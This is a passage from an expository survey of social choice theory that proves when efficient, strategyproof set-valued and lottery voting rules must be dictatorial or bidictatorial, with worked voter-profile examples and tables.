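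When voters report only strict rankings of alternatives, the argument uses Feldman's method, which Rodríguez Álvarez extends to unequal priors in his paper on single-peaked preferences. The method turns a set-valued rule into a lottery rule by letting each member *x* of the chosen set win with its prior probability *λ*(*x*) divided by the total prior probability of the set. If, for every utility function that fits a voter's ranking, no misreport can raise his conditional expected utility under the set-valued rule, then the lottery rule is strongly strategyproof. By Gibbard's theorem, it is then a random dictatorship in which each voter *i* has a fixed weight *p*(*i*).

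Suppose voter *i* alone ranks *a* first and all others rank *b* first. Then *a* wins with probability *p*(*i*). If this is strictly between 0 and 1, the chosen set must be {*a*, *b*}, and so

*p*(*i*) = *λ*(*a*) / (*λ*(*a*) + *λ*(*b*)).

Now exchange *a* and *b* in every ranking. Voter *i*'s favourite is *b*, which must win with the same probability *p*(*i*), so

*p*(*i*) = *λ*(*b*) / (*λ*(*a*) + *λ*(*b*)).

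Both equations can hold only if *λ*(*a*) = *λ*(*b*). The same argument works for every pair of alternatives. If any pair has unequal probabilities, each voter's weight must be 0 or 1, and since the weights add up to 1, one voter is a dictator. Every unequal prior therefore produces a dictator when ballots rank only alternatives.

Gibbard's theorem allows many voters to have some influence, but each voter's weight must stay the same whichever alternative he likes best. With unequal odds, the chance of winning from a tie depends on the alternative, so only a rule that never returns a tie can keep the weights constant.

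### Dictatorial or constant

A designer who collects only rankings of alternatives and does not know the voters' priors can require that no misreport be profitable for any prior and any utility function that fits the voter's ranking. This requirement is the strong version of Fishburn-strategyproofness. Zhou and Ching (2002), in *Multi-valued strategy-proof social choice rules*, showed that if there are at least three alternatives, every rule that satisfies it is either dictatorial or constant, returning the same set at every profile.

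Suppose honesty gives a voter the set *X* and a lie would give him a different set *Y*. With strict rankings, the condition requires that

1. every alternative that is only in *X* is better than everything in *Y*, and
2. everything in *X* is better than every alternative that is only in *Y*.

Tanaka (田中, 2006) works through the proof in *社会的選択理論の種々相*, a Japanese survey of social choice theory. The first step is to show that whenever a rule returns several alternatives at once, it must return every alternative that it ever returns.

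Suppose instead that the rule returns *a* and *b* but not *c* at one profile, and returns *c* at another. At the first profile, take a voter who prefers *a* to *b* and ranks *c* below both, and let him move *c* between them. If *c* entered the set, it would be in the set he gets by reporting his new ranking honestly but not in the set he could get by reporting the old one. By part 1, he would then have to prefer *c* to *a*, but he ranks it lower, so *c* stays out of the set.

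Next, let him lift *c* to the top. If *c* entered the set now, a voter with the previous ranking could bring it in by lying. By part 2, *c* would have to be worse than *b*, but the previous ranking placed it higher. So *c* stays out again. (If he already ranked *c* above *b*, only this second change is needed.)

No other alternative can enter or leave the set during these changes, because it would have to be better than the other alternatives in the set under one ranking and worse under the other, and the voter has moved only *c*. The set therefore stays the same.

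Repeating this for every voter leads to a profile at which everyone ranks *c* first and the rule still leaves it out, which is impossible. Suppose the voters start from a profile at which the rule returns *c* and switch one at a time to their rankings with *c* first. After each switch *c* must remain in the set, since otherwise the voter who just switched could get it back by reporting his earlier ranking.

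The argument works only when two alternatives are tied, because *c* passes them in separate steps. If a rule returns only *a*, a voter can lift *c* past *a* in one step, and *c* may replace *a* as the outcome.

If a rule can return every alternative, it now has only two kinds of result, a single alternative or the whole set. If both occur, then in some case one voter can change the result from the whole set to {*x*} by changing their ranking. By part 1, the ranking that gives the whole set must place *x* last, and by part 2, the ranking that gives {*x*} must place *x* first.

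Suppose this voter submits a third ranking, with *x* neither first nor last. If the rule returns the whole set, he could get {*x*} by lying, so *x* would have to be last, which it is not. If the rule returns a single alternative, that alternative must be last in the ranking that gives the whole set, so it must be *x*. But it must also be first in the third ranking, and *x* is not. Both cases are impossible, so a rule of this kind either always returns the whole set or always returns a single alternative. If it always returns a single alternative, it is dictatorial by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

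An efficient rule cannot be constant, because it must return {*x*} whenever all voters rank *x* first, whichever alternative *x* is. An efficient rule that satisfies the strong condition is therefore dictatorial.

A second theorem by Zhou and Ching covers alternatives that form a continuum, such as possible budgets, if voters' preferences are continuous. Continuity rules out some rankings used in the proof above, because a voter cannot rank one budget at the top and all nearby budgets at the bottom. The conclusion is the same if the rule can return at least three alternatives. As Tanaka explains, the proof first builds a single-winner rule by letting one voter pick his favourite member of each chosen set. This rule is strategyproof and therefore has a dictator. If the original rule ever returns a tie, the dictator must be the voter who picks, so his favourite is always in the chosen set.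 Since any voter could be the one who picks, the chosen set always includes everyone's favourite. The rest of the proof shows that it must then include every alternative.

This result is much more restrictive than the Duggan-Schwartz theorem, which allows the omninomination rule. The two theorems use different definitions of manipulation. If voter 2 is the only other voter in the opening example, voter 1 can also change {*a*, *b*} to {*b*, *c*} under the omninomination rule by lying. An optimist would not gain, because he would lose his best possible winner, *a*. A pessimist would not gain either, because *b* could still win. But a voter would gain if he believed that *c* was much stronger than *a* in a tie-break.

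When voters share a prior, guarding against a single unequal one is enough to force dictatorship, even if no other prior is considered. To avoid dictatorship, a designer must either make the odds equal, for example by promising to draw lots, or accept that some voters might gain by lying. Weak Fishburn-strategyproofness allows such gains, and the omninomination and Pareto rules satisfy this weaker condition for strict rankings.

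### One dissenting voter

Benoît (2002), in *Strategic manipulation in voting games when lotteries and ties are permitted*, also lets rules use voters' complete rankings of sets or lotteries. He replaces the usual unanimity condition with near-unanimity, which requires the rule to return an alternative alone if it is the favourite of all voters, or all but one. Under mild conditions, no strategyproof rule satisfies near-unanimity, even if voters can have only some of these rankings.

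Residual resoluteness, a condition in the Duggan-Schwartz theorem, is similar to near-unanimity but weaker. It applies to a lone dissenter only if he ranks the others' favourite second and agrees with them about everything else, whereas near-unanimity applies even if he ranks their favourite last.

With three or more voters, every rule discussed so far that is strategyproof in some sense and efficient for strict rankings violates near-unanimity. If a dictator is the lone dissenter, the rule returns his favourite. If two voters share the choice, either of them can dissent alone and keep his favourite in the set. Under the omninomination and Pareto rules, any voter can.

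Efficiency does not imply near-unanimity, because no alternative dominates the dissenter's favourite. The theorem therefore does not exclude efficient and strategyproof rules, but under any such rule, there is a profile at which one voter prevents the favourite shared by all the others from winning outright.

Near-unanimity is very demanding for rules that use chance. In a random dictatorship with 1,000 equally weighted voters, a lone dissenter's favourite wins with a probability of only 0.1%, but even this violates near-unanimity. A committee might reasonably accept such a small chance if it gives everyone a reason to vote honestly.

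### Choosing the shortlist by lottery

Karmokar and colleagues study rules that use a lottery to choose a shortlist before the final draw. If voters may have any priors, every such rule that is unanimous and strategyproof is a random dictatorship. The shortlist then never contains more than one alternative, so allowing ties makes no additional rules possible.

Their definition of strategyproofness uses stochastic dominance over sets. For every set *X*, no misreport may raise the probability that the voter gets a set at least as good as *X*. They prefer this to comparing the alternatives' chances of being the final winner because voters with different priors expect different winners from the same shortlist, and because many combinations of utilities and priors can produce the same ordering of sets.

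The definition is stricter than it needs to be when the tie-breaking odds are equal. The shortlist {*a*, *b*} then gives *a* and *b* the same final chances as a coin toss between {*a*} and {*b*}, so a voter who cares only about the final winner is indifferent between the shortlist and the coin toss. But the definition would count a misreport that turned either one into the other as a manipulation, because a voter who likes *a* best ranks {*a*} above {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*} above {*b*}.

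The proof for two voters with arbitrary priors shows why ties disappear. If a voter switches between two orderings that have the same sets at the top, or the same sets at the bottom, the total probability of those sets cannot change, since he would otherwise gain by switching in one direction or the other. Suppose voter 1 likes *a* best and voter 2 likes *b* best.

1. Let voter 1's ordering begin {*a*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*b*} and voter 2's begin {*b*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*}. If voter 2 submitted voter 1's ordering instead, the rule would return {*a*} by unanimity. Both orderings have the same three sets at the top, so their total probability must be 1 here too. The rule can only return one of these three sets.
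2. Further switches of this kind show that the three probabilities stay the same as long as at least one voter ranks {*a*, *b*} second, however the other voter orders the sets below his favourite.
3. Let voter 1 rank {*a*, *b*} second. Let voter 2 submit an ordering that begins {*c*}, {*a*, *c*} and ends {*a*, *b*}, {*a*}. The first two steps, applied to *a* and *c*, show that the rule never returns {*a*, *b*} at this profile. Now let voter 2 switch to an ordering that starts with {*b*} but has the same last two sets. The probabilities of these two sets cannot change, so {*a*, *b*} still has probability zero. By the second step, this is its probability at all the profiles considered there.

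The rule therefore returns either {*a*} or {*b*} at these profiles. The same holds for any other orderings with the same favourites, because the voters can switch to them one at a time, and a voter who keeps his favourite at the top cannot change that favourite's probability. The probabilities of {*a*} and {*b*} thus still add up to 1. This makes the rule an ordinary lottery rule over alternatives, so Gibbard's theorem applies. Karmokar and colleagues extend the result to larger electorates by induction.

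The third step requires unequal priors. The ordering that begins {*c*}, {*a*, *c*} ends with {*a*}, so the voter likes *a* least. Yet he prefers {*a*, *c*} to {*b*, *c*}. This makes sense if *a* is so weak that *c* would almost certainly beat it. For example, he might have utilities of 1 for *c*, 0.1 for *b* and 0 for *a*, and prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then {*a*, *c*} has an expected utility of about 0.86, and {*b*, *c*} has 0.7. With equal odds, he would always prefer {*b*, *c*}, and the proof would fail here.

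### Drawing pairs of voters

When the tie-breaking odds are equal, a unanimous and strategyproof lottery over shortlists uses only the voters' favourites and never returns more than two alternatives. If there are at most three voters, or at least four alternatives, it must be one of the lotteries over pairs of voters described earlier.

Suppose there are three voters, and the rule draws voter 1 alone with probability 0.2, voter 2 alone with 0.1, voter 3 alone with 0.1, voters 1 and 2 together with 0.2, and voters 2 and 3 together with 0.4. If their favourites are *a*, *a* and *b*, it returns {*a*} with probability 0.5, {*a*, *b*} with 0.4 and {*b*} with 0.1.

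If the committee then draws lots, *a* wins with probability 0.7. A random dictatorship with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gives the same result. In general, a voter's weight is the probability that the rule draws him alone plus half the probability that it draws him with someone else. Drawing pairs changes which shortlists appear, but each alternative wins with the same probability as under some random dictatorship.

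The proof uses the fact that when one voter changes his favourite from *p* to *r*, probability can move only among {*p*}, {*p*, *r*} and {*r*}, or between {*p*, *w*} and {*r*, *w*} for another alternative *w*. If three voters have three different favourites, the probability of each shortlist shows how often the rule draws a particular voter or pair. Because probability can move only in the ways above, these numbers are the same at all other profiles.

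### Three alternatives and four voters

With exactly three alternatives and at least four voters, other rules are possible, and Karmokar and colleagues give an example that is both anonymous and neutral. The table shows the probability of each shortlist for three combinations of favourites. The last row adds the chance that *a* wins if the committee then draws lots.

| Shortlist | *a*, *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *a*, *a*, *c* | *a*, *a*, *c*, *c* |
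|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| {*b*} | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| {*c*} | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| {*a*, *b*} | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| {*a*, *c*} | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| {*b*, *c*} | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Final chance of *a* | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

No lottery over pairs of voters gives these numbers. In the first column, {*b*, *c*} has a probability of 0.09, and such a lottery could return it only by drawing voters 3 and 4. Since the rule is anonymous, every other pair of voters must also be drawn with probability 0.09. The lottery returns {*a*, *b*} when it draws voter 3 with voter 1 or voter 2, so the probability of {*a*, *b*} should be 0.18, but it is 0.23.

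The example instead assigns a weight *v*(*S*) to every group *S* of voters. If *S* is the group whose favourite is *x*, the rule returns {*x*} with probability *v*(*S*). If *T* is the group whose favourite is *y*, it returns {*x*, *y*} with probability

*v*(*S* ∪ *T*) − *v*(*S*) − *v*(*T*).

In the example, groups of one, two, three and four voters have weights of 0.09, 0.27, 0.59 and 1. The probability of {*a*, *b*} in the first column is therefore 0.59 − 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.23.

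For three alternatives and at least four voters, Karmokar and colleagues prove that a rule is unanimous and strategyproof exactly when it has this form and its weights meet four conditions. The empty group has weight 0 and the whole electorate has weight 1. Adding a voter never lowers a group's weight. A voter adds at least as much weight to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Finally, for any division of the electorate into three groups *S*, *T* and *U*,

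*v*(*S* ∪ *T*) + *v*(*S* ∪ *U*) + *v*(*T* ∪ *U*) = 1 + *v*(*S*) + *v*(*T*) + *v*(*U*).

This equation ensures that the probabilities of all shortlists add up to 1. With four voters and equal treatment, it fixes the weight of three voters at 0.5 more than the weight of one, but it doesn't determine the weight of two. If the weight of one voter is 0.09, the weight of two can be anything from 0.18 to 0.34. Drawing pairs would require the weight of two to be about 0.287, but the example uses 0.27.

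A fourth alternative removes this freedom, because all four voters can then have different favourites. At such a profile there are four possible shortlists with one member and six with two. Write *v*₁ and *v*₂ for the weights of one and two voters. The probabilities add up to 1 only if

4*v*₁ + 6(*v*₂ − 2*v*₁) = 1.

If *v*₁ is 0.09, then *v*₂ must be about 0.287, the weight that drawing pairs requires. With only three alternatives, at least two of the four voters share a favourite, so this restriction never applies.

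The larger class of rules gives a committee no new final odds. In all three columns, *a* wins as often as it would if the committee drew one of the four voters at random and chose his favourite. The class also contains no new rules that return a shortlist without a lottery. Under such a rule, every group has weight 0 or 1, and there is a smallest group with weight 1. If that group had three or more members, they could split their votes among all three alternatives. No single alternative or pair would then have the whole group's support, so every shortlist would have probability zero. The group therefore has at most two members, and the rule returns their favourites.

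## When voters may be indifferent: two dictators under a weaker condition

Feldman's theorem implies that one or two voters control the outcome, but it relies on the strong condition. The weak condition still allows the omninomination rule when rankings are strict, but not when voters may report ties.

Consider three voters and three alternatives.

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *a* and *c* level, then *b* |
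| Voter 2 | *a*, *c*, *b* |
| Voter 3 | *b*, *a*, *c* |

Voters 2 and 3 prefer *a* to *c*, and voter 1 is indifferent, so *a* dominates *c* and the Pareto rule returns {*a*, *b*}. If voter 1 instead pretends to prefer *c* to *a* by reporting *c*, *a*, *b*, nothing dominates *c* and the rule returns {*a*, *b*, *c*}. If the committee draws lots with equal chances, the probability that one of voter 1's two favourites wins rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

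This is a manipulation even under the weak condition. Voter 1 likes *a* and *c* equally and *b* less, so he gains regardless of his exact utilities. He also gains in Fishburn's sense, because the only new member, *c*, is as good as *a* and better than *b*. Kelly's comparison does not rank the two sets, because both contain *a* and *b*, and he prefers *a* to *b*. As Brandt and colleagues note, Feldman showed that the Pareto rule is Kelly-strategyproof even with ties.

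The lie is also fairly safe. Suppose a voter is indifferent only between *a* and *c*. Under the Pareto rule, reporting *c* above *a* can affect only whether one of these two dominates the other. It stops *a* from dominating *c*, and it makes *c* dominate *a* only if all other voters are also indifferent between them. In every other case, a voter with *a* and *c* at the top does at least as well by lying as by telling the truth, so he needs to know very little about the other ballots.

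Banning ties on the ballot would not help. Voter 1 would then have to submit either *a*, *c*, *b* or *c*, *a*, *b*. The two are equally honest, but the second gives him better odds.

### The theorem

Brandt and Lederer show that almost every efficient even-chance rule has this kind of problem:

*If there are at least three voters and three alternatives, and rankings may contain ties, every even-chance rule that is ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof is dictatorial or bidictatorial.*

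The chosen set therefore always lies within the top-ranked alternatives of one or two fixed voters. When these voters have tied favourites, other voters may still decide which of those favourites the rule returns.

The proof is about which groups of voters have power when they act together. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members report the same ranking, the chosen set contains only their top-ranked alternatives. It is nominating if, under the same condition, the chosen set contains at least one of their top-ranked alternatives. A dictator is a decisive group of one, and a nominator is a nominating group of one.

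### If a voter is not a nominator, the others are decisive

Two simple consequences of strategyproofness do much of the work.

- *Top condition.* Suppose a voter switches to a ranking that puts every member of the chosen set at the top. The new set then also contains only alternatives that this ranking puts at the top, since otherwise he would gain by switching back.
- *Bottom condition.* Suppose the chosen set contains only alternatives that a voter ranks last. If he switches to another ranking, the new set still contains only alternatives that he originally ranked last, since otherwise he would gain from the switch.

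Both follow from Kelly-strategyproofness. With their help, Brandt and colleagues prove that, under an efficient rule for at least three alternatives, a group is decisive exactly when the remaining voters are not nominating. (The group must contain at least one voter but not all of them.)

One direction is easy. If a decisive group ranks *a* alone at the top and everyone else ranks *b* alone at the top, the rule returns {*a*}, without *b*, so the other voters are not nominating.

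For the other direction, let *L* be a group that is not nominating and *M* the remaining voters. At some profile, the voters in *L* all report the same ranking, but the chosen set contains none of their favourites.

1. *One winner.* Let the voters in *M* switch one at a time to a ranking that puts the members of this chosen set level at the top. By the top condition, the rule keeps choosing from among them. Let *a* be the one that *L* likes best, or one of these if there are several. By efficiency, the rule now returns nothing that *L* ranks below *a*. If *L* is indifferent between *a* and other alternatives, let its members break these ties in favour of *a*, one at a time. None of them can bring in something he prefers to *a*, because he would gain. After the last switch, *a* dominates the alternatives that were level with it, so by efficiency the rule returns {*a*}.
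2. *A win against opposition.* Let *M* rank *a* first and *b* second, where *b* is one of *L*'s favourites. By the top condition, the rule still returns {*a*}. By efficiency, it can return only *a* or *b*, since *b* dominates everything else. Now let the voters in *L* switch one at a time to a ranking with *b* first and *a* last. If *b* entered the set, the voter who had just switched would have gained, so the result is still {*a*}. By the bottom condition, *L* can now report any ranking without changing this, and by the top condition *M* can rearrange everything below *a*. The rule therefore returns {*a*} whenever all voters in *M* rank *a* alone at the top.
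3. *Other alternatives.* Let *M* rank *a* alone at the top, and let *L* rank *c* first, *b* second and *a* last. The rule returns {*a*}. If *M* lifts *b* level with *a*, the rule can return only these two, and by efficiency it returns {*b*}, because *L* prefers *b*. It still does so after *M* ranks *b* alone at the top. Since *b* is not *L*'s favourite, the second step applies to *b* too. The same argument works for every other alternative.
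4. *Ties at the top.* Suppose the voters in *M* report the same ranking with several alternatives level at the top. If they all ranked one of these alone at the top instead, the rule would return only that alternative. Let them switch back to the common ranking one at a time. By the top condition, the chosen set stays within their tied favourites, so *M* is decisive.

It follows that if a voter is not a nominator, all the other voters together are decisive. A rule with no nominators satisfies Benoît's near-unanimity condition, which requires that when all voters but one have the same favourite, that favourite is the only winner.

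### Removing voters from a decisive group

The next step shrinks decisive groups. Let *K* be a group of at least one voter, and let *i* and *j* be two voters outside it.

*If K together with i is decisive, and K together with j is decisive, then K alone is decisive.*

By the previous result, it is enough to find a profile at which everyone outside *K* reports the same ranking with *a* alone at the top, but the rule does not return *a*. Brandt and Lederer reach one through six profiles. In all of them, the voters in *K* rank *c* first, with *a* and *b* tied below it, and any voters other than *i*, *j* and those in *K* rank *a*, *b*, *c* in that order. Everyone ranks any other alternatives below these three, so by efficiency the rule never returns them.

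| Profile | Voter *i* | Voter *j* | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b*, *a*, *c* | *a*, *c*, *b* | {*a*, *c*} |
| 2 | *a* and *b* level, then *c* | *a*, *c*, *b* | {*a*, *c*} |
| 3 | *a* and *b* level, then *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* | {*a*, *c*} |
| 4 | *b*, *c*, *a* | *a*, *b*, *c* | {*b*, *c*} |
| 5 | *b*, *a*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* | {*c*} |
| 6 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* | {*c*} |

We take the sets at profiles 1 and 4 as given for now. At profiles 2 and 3, *a* dominates *b*, so efficiency excludes *b* and leaves only *a* and *c* as possible winners. The rule must return both at profile 2. If it returned {*a*}, voter *i* would gain by moving from profile 1 to profile 2, and if it returned {*c*}, he would gain by moving back. The same reasoning for voter *j* gives {*a*, *c*} at profile 3.

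Voter *i* can move from profile 3 to profile 5 by breaking his tie between *a* and *b*. At profile 3, the probability that *a* or *b* wins is 1/2. This probability can't be higher at profile 5, so the set there is {*c*}, {*a*, *c*} or {*b*, *c*}. If it were {*b*, *c*}, voter *j* would gain by moving to profile 1, where *a* replaces *b*. If it were {*a*, *c*}, voter *i* would gain by moving to profile 4, where *b* replaces *a*. The set at profile 5 is therefore {*c*}.

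Voter *i* ranks *c* last at profile 5, so by the bottom condition the rule also returns {*c*} at profile 6. Everyone outside *K* now ranks *a* first, but the rule does not return *a*, so *K* is decisive.

The step at profile 5 relies on a fair draw to pick the winner from the chosen set. Under a fair draw, a voter who ranks *a*, *b*, *c* prefers {*a*, *c*} to {*b*, *c*}, but Fishburn's comparison does not rank these two sets, because *c* is worse than *b*.

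The sets at profiles 1 and 4 still need explaining. For profile 1, we start from a profile at which *i* ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, *j* ranks *c*, *a*, *b*, and *K* ranks *b* and *c* level above *a*. If the returned set contained *a*, it would still contain *a* after the voters in *K* switched to *j*'s ranking one at a time, because a voter whose switch removed *a* would be left with only his favourites and would have gained. But after all the switches, *K* and *j* report the same ranking, and since they are decisive together, the rule returns {*c*}. So the original set cannot contain *a*.

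If the rule returns {*b*} at this profile, voter *j*, who ranks *b* last, can switch to the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* without changing the result. Everyone outside *K* then ranks *a* first, but *a* is not chosen, so *K* is decisive and this case is done. Otherwise the rule returns {*c*} or {*b*, *c*}.

Now let *i* switch to *b*, *a*, *c*, and then let *j* switch to *a*, *c*, *b*. After each switch, *a* stays out of the set, because *K* could adopt *i*'s ranking, and *i* and *K* are decisive together. *c* also stays in the set, because if *i*'s switch left only *b*, *i* would have gained by it, and if *j*'s switch left only *b*, *j* would gain by switching back. So *c* still wins with probability at least 1/2.

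Finally, the voters in *K* switch to their ranking in the table, with *c* alone at the top. None of these switches can lower the probability of *c* below 1/2, since the voter would then gain by switching back. This gives profile 1, and the set is {*c*}, {*a*, *c*} or {*b*, *c*}.

The set at profile 1 is not {*b*, *c*}, because *j* ranks *b* last and could get {*c*} by copying *K*. If it is {*c*}, voter *i* can switch to *a*, *b*, *c* without changing the result, because he ranks *c* last. Voter *j* can then do the same, because efficiency excludes *b* and *j* would gain if the switch added *a*. Everyone outside *K* then ranks *a* first, but *a* is not in the set, so *K* is again decisive. The only remaining case is {*a*, *c*}.

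The argument for profile 4 is the same, with *i* and *j* exchanged and *a* and *b* exchanged. Voters outside *K* other than *i* and *j* begin with the ranking *b*, *a*, *c* and switch to *a*, *b*, *c* while the set is {*c*} or {*a*, *c*}. They cannot change the set to {*a*}, because they prefer *a* to *c*. If the set at profile 4 is {*c*}, these voters and *j* all rank *c* last. They can all then adopt *i*'s ranking without changing the result, which again makes *K* decisive.

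### One or two nominators

Suppose a rule had no nominators. Then every group containing all but one of the voters would be decisive. By removing voters as above, we could show that every group of all but two would also be decisive, and so on down to single voters. Every voter would then be a dictator, which is impossible when two voters have different favourites, so there is at least one nominator.

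The opening example shows that there cannot be three nominators. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 are nominators, any other voters are indifferent between *a*, *b* and *c*, and everyone ranks any other alternatives below these three. When voter 1 is honest, *a* dominates *c*, so an efficient rule can return only *a* and *b*, and it must return both because they are the favourites of voters 2 and 3. When voter 1 reports *c*, *a*, *b* instead, each of the three nominators has a different favourite, so the rule returns {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Voter 1 therefore gains by misreporting under every efficient rule with three nominators, including the Pareto rule.

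The nominators are also decisive together. Suppose there are five voters and only 1 and 2 are nominators. Then any four voters that include both 1 and 2 are decisive. Since {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5} are decisive, so is their overlap {1, 2, 3}. In the same way, {1, 2, 4} is decisive, and so is its overlap with {1, 2, 3}, which is {1, 2}.

A single nominator is decisive alone and therefore a dictator. Two nominators who report the same ranking can confine the chosen set to their favourites. The last part of the proof shows that the set lies within their favourites even when they disagree.

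### Why a compromise cannot enter the set

Suppose voters 1 and 2 are the nominators. Voter 1 prefers *a* to *c* to *b*, voter 2 prefers *b* to *c* to *a*, and voter 3 ranks *c* first. Could the rule return {*a*, *b*, *c*}, so that the compromise *c* has a chance of being chosen?

Voter 1's favourite, *a*, would then win with probability 1/3. Suppose voters 2 and 3 switch one at a time to a ranking with *b* and *c* tied above *a*. The probability of *a* cannot rise, because the voter who just switched could lower it by switching back. At the final profile *c* dominates *b*, so by efficiency the rule can return only *a* and *c*. It must return both, because voter 1 nominates *a* and voter 2 now nominates *c*. The probability of *a* has therefore risen from 1/3 to 1/2, which is a contradiction.

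The general argument depends on how the favourites of the two nominators, *i* and *j*, overlap.

**No shared favourites.** Suppose *i*'s favourites make up less than half of the chosen set. Now suppose everyone else switches to a ranking that ties *i*'s favourites at the bottom and all other alternatives at the top. The share of *i*'s favourites cannot rise, so it stays below one half. By efficiency, the rest of the set now consists of alternatives *i* ranks second.

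Let *i* then report one favourite, *a*, alone in first place and one of his second choices, *b*, alone in second place. By efficiency, the rule can return only these two, and since both voters are nominators, it returns both. The share of *i*'s favourites rises to one half and the rest of the set is still his second choice, so he gains, which contradicts strategyproofness. His favourites must therefore make up at least half of the set, and so must *j*'s. Since the two voters share no favourites, the set contains only alternatives that are a favourite of one of them.

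Suppose every favourite of *i* is also a favourite of *j*. If *j* copied *i*'s ranking, the chosen set would contain only favourites of *i*, because the two are decisive together. So *j* can always obtain a set that contains only his own favourites. Because the rule is strategyproof, it must also give him such a set when he reports his true ranking.

Suppose the nominators *i* and *j* share some favourites, and other alternatives are favourites of only one of them. Let *i* rank only the shared favourites at the top, and let all voters other than *i* and *j* rank every favourite of either nominator tied at the bottom. By the previous case, the chosen set lies within *j*'s favourites, and by efficiency it contains only shared ones. When *i* returns to his original ranking, the top condition keeps the set within his favourites. When the other voters return to theirs, the bottom condition keeps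 the set within the two nominators' combined favourites.

In the first case, the rule must also return equally many favourites of each nominator when the two share none. If voter 1's favourites are *a* and *c* and voter 2's only favourite is *b*, the rule may return {*a*, *b*} or {*b*, *c*}, but not all three.

### Two serial dictatorships

Bidictatorial rules that meet the theorem's conditions can be built from serial dictatorships, in which the voters act in a fixed order. The first voter keeps only his favourite alternatives, the second keeps only those he likes best among them, and so on. If several alternatives remain at the end, the rule picks the first alphabetically.

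The winner is efficient because an alternative that dominated it would survive every stage that the winner survives, and a voter who preferred that alternative would then have removed the winner. No voter can gain by lying, because the earlier voters determine which alternatives he can choose from, and an honest report keeps his favourites among them.

Suppose a fair coin decides between two serial dictatorships in which different voters go first. If they pick different alternatives, each wins with probability 1/2, and if they pick the same one, it wins for certain, so the combination is an even-chance rule. It remains efficient, and because no voter can gain by lying under either serial dictatorship, it satisfies even the strong condition.

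In the opening example, suppose the two orders are 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1. Under the first, voter 1 keeps *a* and *c*, and voter 2 chooses *a*. Under the second, voter 3 chooses *b*, so the rule returns {*a*, *b*}. If voter 1 reports *c* as his only favourite, the rule returns {*b*, *c*}, and his chance of getting a favourite is still 1/2. Here *c* replaces *a* in the set, whereas under the Pareto rule it joined *a*.

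When nobody reports a tie, such a rule returns the two leading voters' favourites. For strict rankings, the theorem thus leads to the same rules as Feldman's, but from a weaker condition. The weaker condition suffices because the rule must also accept ballots with ties, and no extension of the omninomination rule to such ballots is both efficient and weakly strategyproof.

### How unequal odds help

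Brandt and Lederer show that none of the theorem's three conditions is redundant. For each condition in the table, the rule on the right satisfies the other two conditions and is neither dictatorial nor bidictatorial.

| Condition dropped | Rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Ex post efficiency | Always return every alternative |
| Weak strategyproofness | Pareto rule |
| Equal chances | Random serial dictatorship |

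Random serial dictatorship draws an order of the voters uniformly at random and then runs serial dictatorship in that order. In the opening example there are six orders. If voter 1 goes first, he keeps *a* and *c*, and whoever follows chooses *a*. Voter 2 chooses *a* if he goes first, and voter 3 chooses *b* if he does. The table compares the result with that of the Pareto rule when a fair draw breaks ties.

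| | Voter 1 is honest | Voter 1 reports *c*, *a*, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto rule | *a* 1/2, *b* 1/2 | 1/3 each |
| His chance of a favourite | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Random serial dictatorship | *a* 2/3, *b* 1/3 | 1/3 each |
| His chance of a favourite | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Under random serial dictatorship, voter 1's honest vote raises the probability of *a* to 2/3. Under the Pareto rule, his support affects the outcome only if he brings in a second favourite.

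Random serial dictatorship treats all voters alike, so unequal odds can reconcile fairness with efficiency and strategyproofness even when voters report ties. However, these odds depend on the ballots, unlike the odds in an unequal prior.

### Fairness under Fishburn's comparison

An anonymous rule cannot favour one or two fixed voters, so the theorem implies that no anonymous even-chance rule is both efficient and weakly strategyproof when rankings may contain ties.

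Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2022), in *Strategyproof social choice when preferences and outcomes may contain ties*, had already proved this result, and they also proved it for a weaker condition, Fishburn-strategyproofness. If rankings may contain ties and there are enough voters and alternatives, no anonymous and efficient rule satisfies this condition. The impossibility therefore holds whether ties are broken by a fair draw or by a chair using a ranking that the voters do not know. The proof encodes a case with a fixed number of voters and alternatives as a very large formula of propositional logic, which a computer then shows cannot be satisfied.

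Parts of the hand proof also work for Fishburn's comparison. Voter 1 still gains in Fishburn's sense by lying in the opening example, so an efficient and Fishburn-strategyproof rule has at most two nominators. If the rule is also anonymous and there are at least three voters, it has none, because if one voter were a nominator, all would be. Every group of all but one voter is then decisive. Brandt and colleagues point out that the computer-generated proof also has a crucial step showing that some voter is not a nominator. The argument for removing further voters from a decisive group does not carry over, because it relies on comparisons such as {*a*, *c*} with {*b*, *c*}.

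The theorem based on Fishburn's comparison assumes less knowledge of the tie-break than the theorem for equal chances, but it excludes only anonymous rules. The theorem for equal chances covers every efficient rule and shows who controls the result. Neither conclusion extends to Kelly's comparison, because the Pareto rule is Kelly-strategyproof.

### Lotteries without equal chances

The theorem does not rule out random serial dictatorship, but this rule can return a lottery that is worse than another for some voters and better for none. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with four voters.

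| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *a* and *c* level, then *b* and *d* level |
| Voter 2 | *b* and *d* level, then *a* and *c* level |
| Voter 3 | *a* and *d* level, then *b*, then *c* |
| Voter 4 | *b* and *c* level, then *a*, then *d* |

Here *a* and *b* each win with probability 7/24, and *c* and *d* each win with probability 5/24. A fair coin toss between *a* and *b* would be better. All four voters would still have a 1/2 chance of getting a favourite. Voter 3 would no longer risk getting *c*, which he ranks last, and voter 4 would no longer risk getting *d*. Both would gain for every utility function that fits their rankings, and voters 1 and 2 would lose nothing.

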